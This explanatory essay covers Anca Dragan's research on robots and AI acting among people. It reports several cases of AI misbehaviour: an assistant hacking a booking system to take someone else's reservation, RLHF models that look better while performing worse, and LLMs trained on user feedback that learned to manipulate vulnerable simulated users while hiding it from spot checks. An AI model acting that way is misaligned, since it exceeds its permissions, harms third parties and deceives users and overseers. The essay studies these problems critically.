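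In the abstract of her undated talk *Lessons from aligning robots to human preferences*, Dragan gives two reasons why learned reward models fail. They pick up on confounding variables that are easier to learn than the real values, and they misinterpret human feedback. *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (Dragan, 2024) illustrates both with hypothetical cases. In one, people like answers with a few emojis, so the reward model may learn that emojis are good, and the language model puts them everywhere.

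In her other case, a user asks for a table at a full restaurant. The assistant hacks the booking system and replaces someone else's reservation with the user's. The user sees a reservation and gives a thumbs up. The user approved of having a table, but the reward model gives credit for everything the assistant did to get one. Dragan also cites an experiment on a task where the researchers knew the true reward. RLHF made the model look better to human evaluators while its actual performance got worse.

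Her worries have changed. She used to imagine a robot that was told to clean up a room and destroyed a house of cards because it had no information that anyone cared about it. The work on reading preferences from a room was partly a response to that worry. By October 2024, Google's Gemini could infer that the owner probably wanted to keep the house of cards. But training optimizes for the learned reward, not for what the model can infer about people's wishes.

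Dragan thinks asking a model what people want is a promising direction, but the answers were too unstable when she gave the talk. In her example, when the prompt asked for a yes or no and an explanation, the model rejected a plan to make people merely think they were happy. It approved the same plan when the prompt asked only for a yes or no.

A model that misunderstands people has no reason to hide what it does, so people have plenty of chances to correct it. Dragan worries more about a model that knows its goal isn't what people want, because it can pursue that goal on a large scale only by deceiving them.

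## Acting among people who react

Even a robot that understands what people want can treat them as moving obstacles. Dragan objects to this because people change what they do in response to the robot. Her example is a car trying to merge onto a busy highway.

The basic approach is to predict where the other cars will go and stay out of their way. The merging car predicts that the cars in the lane will keep going, finds that any path into the lane would cross one of theirs, and waits. It can get stuck even though its predictions stay correct for as long as it waits. If it edged forward, another driver might slow down and let it in.

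### Planning for a response

*Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) built this response into the car's planning. It used inverse reinforcement learning to estimate what human drivers value. The car predicts how a driver with those values would respond to each plan it considers, then picks the plan that scores best given that response.

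Suppose that waiting is worth 0 to the merging car, merging successfully is worth 5, and a collision is worth −100. The nearest driver in the lane would rather brake than crash. If the car predicts that this driver will keep going, it compares −100 with 0 and waits. If it predicts that the driver will brake in response, it compares 5 with 0 and merges. Merging is a bad idea if the driver is looking at a phone and doesn't react. With these numbers, merging is better than waiting on average only if the chance that the driver fails to react is below about 5%.

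Dragan compares the situation to an underactuated system, a machine with more ways of moving than motors. A standard example is a cart with a pole hinged on top. The motor moves only the cart, but a controller can keep the pole upright by moving the cart. In traffic, the car controls its own steering and speed and can influence the other driver, but it can't decide what they do.

The other driver has goals, unlike the pole. Dragan calls driving a general-sum game, meaning that the players' interests overlap but aren't identical. Neither driver wants an accident, but each wants to get home faster. Such a game can have several equilibria, combinations of choices that no player would want to change alone. In the merge, either the car or the driver can go while the other yields.

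Robots don't usually solve this game exactly. Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, explains that doing so takes too much computation, that the robot wouldn't know which equilibrium the person had in mind, and that people don't make everyday decisions this way. Her group simplified the problem by assuming that the person takes the robot's plan as fixed and does the best they can in response. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* describes this approach as a leader–follower game.

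The car in the 2016 study influenced other drivers in several ways. It merged in front of a driver to make them slow down, blocked two lanes to move a driver into a third, and backed up slightly at an intersection so that the other driver would go first. Nobody had programmed these maneuvers. Dragan reports that in a user study with a driving simulator, the car earned significantly more reward than one that treated people as obstacles. This was the car's own reward, so the result doesn't show that the other drivers were better off.

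Real drivers can also try to lead. Fridman mentions a runner's advice that people will move out of your way if you don't make eye contact. He thinks this works because it shows that you are unlikely to change course, whereas a hesitant nudge shows that others can still influence you. A driver who behaves like the runner violates the shortcut's assumption, and a car that counts on that driver to yield may have to brake hard.

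Robots can often coordinate well with people without planning to influence them. Dragan describes an online experiment in which 234 people shared a route-planning task with a simulated robot. Teams finished significantly faster when the robot replanned after each move the person made than when it stuck to its original plan. They did better still when the robot also inferred where the person was heading next.

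### Acting to find out

Before merging, the car tries to determine whether the driver beside it is cautious or aggressive. Watching doesn't help much, because both kinds of driver behave alike when they only have to go straight. Dragan says that a car that tries to stay safe with either kind ends up driving next to the other driver indefinitely. It can learn more by nudging toward the other driver's lane and checking whether they slow down.

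The table shows what a car that starts with even odds learns from each approach, using made-up percentages.

| What the car does | Cautious drivers who slow down | Aggressive drivers who slow down | Belief in "cautious" if the driver slows down | Belief in "cautious" if they don't |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drives alongside | 5% | 5% | 50% | 50% |
| Nudges | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |

In *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State* (2016), Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues had the car choose such actions itself. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which is 1 bit for an even guess between two possibilities. After the nudge in the table, 0.72 bits remain whatever the driver does, so the nudge removes 0.28 bits. If the car were already 95% sure that the driver was cautious, the same nudge would remove only 0.06 bits on average. The car adds this expected reduction to a weighted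 score for ordinary driving, which includes avoiding collisions, so a nudge adds less to the total as the car becomes more certain.

Dragan describes the work to Fridman in terms of aggressive and defensive drivers, but the experiment tested whether the car could distinguish attentive drivers from distracted ones. Eight people aged 21 to 26 used a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. They either watched the road or played a game on a phone. The car nudged into their lane, braked in front of them or inched into an intersection. The researchers compared it with a car that estimated drivers' attentiveness only from what it happened to observe.

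The probing car was better at identifying both attentive and distracted drivers (p < 0.0001). Across both cars, the estimated probability that a driver was attentive averaged 66% for attentive drivers and 34% for distracted ones, so the estimates were often far from certain. The analysis appears to count many moments from each drive as data, and the p-value is weak evidence of how drivers other than these eight would react.

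The researchers modeled distracted drivers as putting less weight on avoiding collisions. This may predict their driving well enough, but people on their phones presumably want to avoid a crash as much as anyone and just don't see the other car. They are another example of people acting on wrong beliefs, and a robot that treated the lower weight as their real preference would misjudge what they want.

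Probing is also most dangerous with distracted drivers, who are the most important to identify. In the study, the car braked less sharply in front of distracted drivers and returned to its own lane when one didn't react. Sadigh and colleagues did not test whether people accept being probed, and they point out that probing might make a defensive driver more aggressive. The probe would then have changed the driving style it was meant to measure. Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, combined this method with the merging work and reported that probing also made the car more efficient.

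### Helping people understand the robot

People draw conclusions about robots too. If a car cuts someone off, they conclude that it is aggressive, and if a robot heads for a door, they expect it to go through. Dragan's group included the person's belief about the robot in the state the robot plans over. The robot assumes that people update this belief by Bayes' rule, and it chooses actions that lead them to the correct conclusion. For example, a robot arm reaching for the right-hand one of two bottles can swing further right than it needs to. Dragan reports that people worked out the arm's goal faster when it exaggerated like this.

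In *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (2017), Huang, Held and colleagues tried to teach people a simulated car's whole driving style. The car could pick examples from 21,216 highway situations. A tight merge reveals much more than an empty road about how the car trades safety against speed.

If people reasoned perfectly, one well-chosen example would be enough, because only one of the candidate reward functions would produce exactly that path. The researchers doubted that people could make such fine distinctions, so they compared several models of how people might reason approximately. They recruited 191 people online and kept the 161 who passed an attention check. After seeing the examples, participants had to pick the car's path from four options in each of six new situations.

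The best model assumed that people rule out a driving style only if it would have produced a visibly different path. Examples chosen with this model taught people significantly better than the single example chosen for perfect reasoners (p = 0.025), but not significantly better than eight random examples (p = 0.23).

The researchers then found that people who had only seen the car merge in front of others tended to think it always would. These people did worse on situations where it merged behind than people who had seen no merging at all. When the researchers made sure the examples covered every type of maneuver, the method did beat the random examples (p = 0.049), though the result is borderline and they did not correct for multiple comparisons. People seem to copy patterns of behavior as well as infer goals, and the model does not account for the copying.

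### From influence to manipulation

Huang's car is designed to give people an accurate picture of itself, but the same calculation can also produce an inaccurate one. For example, if 80% of drivers yield to a car they believe is aggressive and 30% yield to one they believe is cautious, a cautious car would have a better chance of merging if it looked aggressive.

Dragan's group avoided this by rewarding the robot for giving people accurate beliefs. In 2017, however, Dragan wrote that they were working on getting communication to emerge from the robot's pursuit of its own reward. A robot like that would mislead people whenever doing so earned it more reward than informing them.

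Influence can also serve people's interests. Dragan gives the example of a robot handing someone a mug. People tend to take it with the most comfortable grip, even if they will then have to twist their arm to put it on a shelf. The robot can hold the mug so that the most comfortable grip also works well for the shelf. This is harmless because the robot and the person share a goal. When the car blocks two lanes, by contrast, it uses the other driver's wishes only to predict what they will do.

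The problem gets worse when a system can change what people want. If a robot earns reward for satisfying someone's preferences, it can earn more by making those preferences easier to satisfy. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Micah Carroll, Dragan and their co-authors compared eight ways to define alignment when preferences can change. Every definition either allowed influence that people might not want or made the system too cautious to be useful. For example, a system that must never change anyone's preferences could hardly teach them anything.

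In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Carroll, Dragan and others tested language models for this by training them to get positive feedback from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate and deceive some of the users. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to pick them out and behaved appropriately with everyone else, so a developer who checked a small random sample of conversations could easily miss the manipulation. Additional safety training and using another model as a judge helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

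These models learned the tactics without being given an explicit formula for influencing people, because the tactics earned reward, much as in other cases of reward hacking. The objection therefore applies to any system that learns from people's reactions, not just to systems that plan with a model of people. But the users were simulated, so the experiment doesn't show how often real people would fall for the tactics.

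### Models of people built only from data

Planning for people's reactions requires a model that predicts them. Dragan prefers to assume that people have intentions, because a model fitted only to recordings is unreliable in unfamiliar situations. She warns that a robot planning with such a model tends to end up in those situations, since its best response to the model easily goes beyond what the recordings cover. She says that what to assume is a very open question.

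Dragan co-authored *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019), which studied the issue with a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two players share a kitchen, put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and serve it.

AI systems often learn games by playing against copies of themselves. This works well in competitive games, where a human opponent's mistakes only help the AI. In a cooperative game, the AI may rely on its partner to play well. The paper gives a small example in which the AI expects 8 points, its human partner makes the wrong move, and both get 1.

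The researchers trained one agent with copies of itself, one with a varied population of agents, and one with a model that had learned to imitate human players from about 16 recorded games per kitchen. They then paired the agents with 60 people in five kitchens. The agent trained with the human model scored significantly higher overall than the other two. It was clearly ahead in three kitchens and about level with the better of the others in the remaining two.

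Agents trained without human data had rigid habits. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they usually acted as if everyone would go round in one direction, and they kept bumping into their human partner until the partner gave way. In another kitchen, they used only one of the two pots and waited there while their partner filled the other.

These results support only part of Dragan's warning. Even with so few recordings, a model fitted to data was clearly better than no model of people, but it had the weaknesses she describes. The imitation sometimes got stuck repeating one action, so the researchers added a rule that made it move at random after three steps in the same place. A planning algorithm that was given one imitation of human play and tested with another got stuck in loops with its partner. The planner did well when it had an exact model of its partner, which nobody has for a real person. Carroll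 and colleagues suggest collecting new data with each version of the agent, or building in assumptions about people's goals. They didn't test a goal-based model, so the study can't show whether Dragan's preferred assumption would have done better.

The imitation may also have helped mainly because its erratic behavior exposed the agent to more situations. The researchers thought this unlikely, but a later result gives it some support. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested four agents with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen. Only the agent built around a diverse set of conventions, or ways of sharing the work, beat the average score that people achieved with an expert human partner (p = 0.045).

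### Dragan's claims about driving

Dragan tells Fridman that autonomous driving in downtown San Francisco would be solved if you removed all the people, including drivers and cyclists, though she says snow and slippery roads might still be somewhat challenging. Fridman is more worried about unusual things that the cars fail to recognize, especially at highway speeds.

Nobody can test the cars in an empty San Francisco, but they have since had to drive among people there. Waymo opened its driverless service in the city to the general public in June 2024. In 2025, a Waymo research team led by Kristofer Kusano reported on 56.7 million driverless miles across several cities. The cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than the team's benchmark for human drivers. Waymo was assessing its own cars, and only in areas where it had chosen to operate. Still, driving among people, which Dragan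 saw as the hard part, turned out to be manageable in those places. The crash figures don't show whether the cars do this by planning for people's reactions, as she recommends, or just by predicting well what people will do.

Dragan also says that when you have the opportunity to use lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light, it is "kind of irresponsible" not to. She calls this a personal opinion and says she doesn't know enough to judge systems that use only cameras. She had a professional tie to one side of the debate through her consulting for Waymo, whose cars use lidar. Fridman has some sympathy for Elon Musk's view that lidar is a crutch, because relying on what works today can keep engineers from finding something better.

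Tesla started a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 using cameras without lidar, with an employee in each car to monitor it. Waymo was already running cars with no one in the driver's seat when Dragan spoke in 2020. This fits her view that lidar is the safer choice, but the companies also differ in their software, maps and testing, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of Waymo's lead comes from lidar.

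Third, she doubts that people are as safe supervising a car that steers itself as they are driving. The car may get into situations the driver would never have got into, and people pay attention differently when they aren't making the decisions. She says research on aircraft has established this second point fairly well.

Fridman accepts the research but says many of its predictions have not matched what he has seen. He thinks people can become more alert when they supervise a system, as long as it is limited enough to need them. He bases this on driving data his team collected and on conversations with drivers. Dragan agrees this is possible if engineers design the car to make an engaged driver better. She objects to designs that expect people to stop driving but be ready to take over.

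The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers, found little evidence in 2024 that partial automation prevents crashes. Its studies covered Nissan and BMW vehicles. This weakens the claim that a supervised car is already safer than an ordinary one, but it doesn't show that supervising the system makes drivers worse. A system could prevent some crashes and cause about as many through inattention, leaving the total about the same.
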